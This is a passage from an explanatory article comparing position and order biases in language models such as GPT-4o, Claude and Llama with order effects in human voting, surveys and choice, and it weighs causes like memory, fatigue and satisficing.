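| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | refused | refused | 5% | 17.5% | 77.5% |

When GPT-4o compared two candidates, it gave more weight to the traits listed first, as Asch's participants did. When it rated the candidates separately, it gave more weight to the traits listed last, and so did the other two models. Claude refused to choose between the candidates because their traits were the same, yet its ratings still sometimes depended on the order of the traits. The study included no new human participants, so it can't show whether the effects are larger in models or in people.

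People's survey answers may also reflect underlying preferences more than models' answers do. When Krosnick and Alwin changed the order of the answer options, the values underlying people's responses stayed essentially the same. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, cited by Didenko and colleagues, found that models' survey answers became close to random after correction for order and labels. Those models are older, and newer ones may have more stable preferences.

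### Letters, repetition and variation

People also prefer some letters to others, but their preferences differ in kind from those of language models. Miller and Krosnick cite research in many countries showing that people like their own initials more than other letters. An electorate could therefore share a preference if some initials are more common than others. In the 1996–97 phone book for Columbus, Ohio, 64% of the pages listed surnames from the first half of the alphabet, so more voters there would be expected to like those letters.

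People's preferences for their own initials partly cancel out because their initials differ, whereas copies of the same model share the same preference, which has nothing to do with their own names. Liking one's own initials is also only loosely similar to Claude 3 Haiku's preference for some candidates' names, the third bias that Yin and colleagues consider new. None of the human studies described here tested whether people prefer an option because it is labeled A or B.

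Models can also be much more consistent than groups of people. At temperature zero, the models that Yin and colleagues tested on pairs of colours chose the same position at least 98% of the time, while the strongest human preferences in the studies above are around 70% to 80%.

These percentages measure different things, however. A model's figure comes from asking the same model many times, while most of the human figures come from many people who each chose once. If 71% of people choose the middle chair, most of them might always choose it, or each might choose it about 71% of the time. Asking the same person repeatedly doesn't show which is true, because people remember their earlier answers. A single person may be as predictable as a model, but a group of people is less predictable, and a company that uses one model for every decision loses that variety.

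Position bias varies between people as well as between models. It is stronger among voters who know less and among survey respondents with lower cognitive sophistication. Beyond the very smallest models, size does not predict the bias well, and an update can change the bias in every copy of a model at once.

### Different causes for similar effects

Several explanations of human order effects depend on limits that models don't share, such as fading memory. *Order effects in choice are selectively modulated by cognitive load* describes an experiment in which people saw a series of artworks and picked their favourites. A distracting task between the artworks weakened the preference for early ones, and a distracting delay at the end weakened the preference for late ones. Similar interruptions affect people's memory in similar ways. A model doesn't forget the first option in this way, because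 it still has the full text when it answers.

Fatigue is another possible cause of order effects in people. Miller and Krosnick argue that voters usually look for reasons to support a candidate, and that they think less about each name as they tire and their short-term memory fills up. This favours the first name. If voters can think only of reasons *against* the candidates, the same process should favour the last name, so in 1998 they predicted that the favoured position would shift with the candidates' quality. The evidence on fatigue is mixed. In the experiment with artworks, tiredness weakened the preference for early options. Models don't get tired, so fatigue can't explain why some of them choose more from the front of long lists.

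A third explanation is satisficing, which means settling for the first acceptable option to save effort. This fits shopping agents that open web pages one at a time better than models answering exam questions, because a model that receives the whole list at once can't save effort by stopping early.

Models could also have learned some human habits from text. If people who write single test questions tend to put the correct answer in the middle, a model trained on many such questions could learn to guess B or C. Attali and Bar-Hillel found that professional test makers balance their answer keys, which removes most of this pattern, so the effect would depend on which questions were in the training data. No study described here has tested this explanation, and it couldn't explain why Llama 3.1 8B nearly always guesses A.

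A narrower version of Yin and colleagues' claim is still plausible. People do favour the middle, and the position they favour can change with the quality of the options. But the human studies don't show people favouring the middle of three documents read in turn, as GPT-4o-mini did with weaker résumés, or a large group choosing the same position 98% of the time. Researchers can use human studies to decide which biases to look for in a model, but not to reliably predict their direction or strength.
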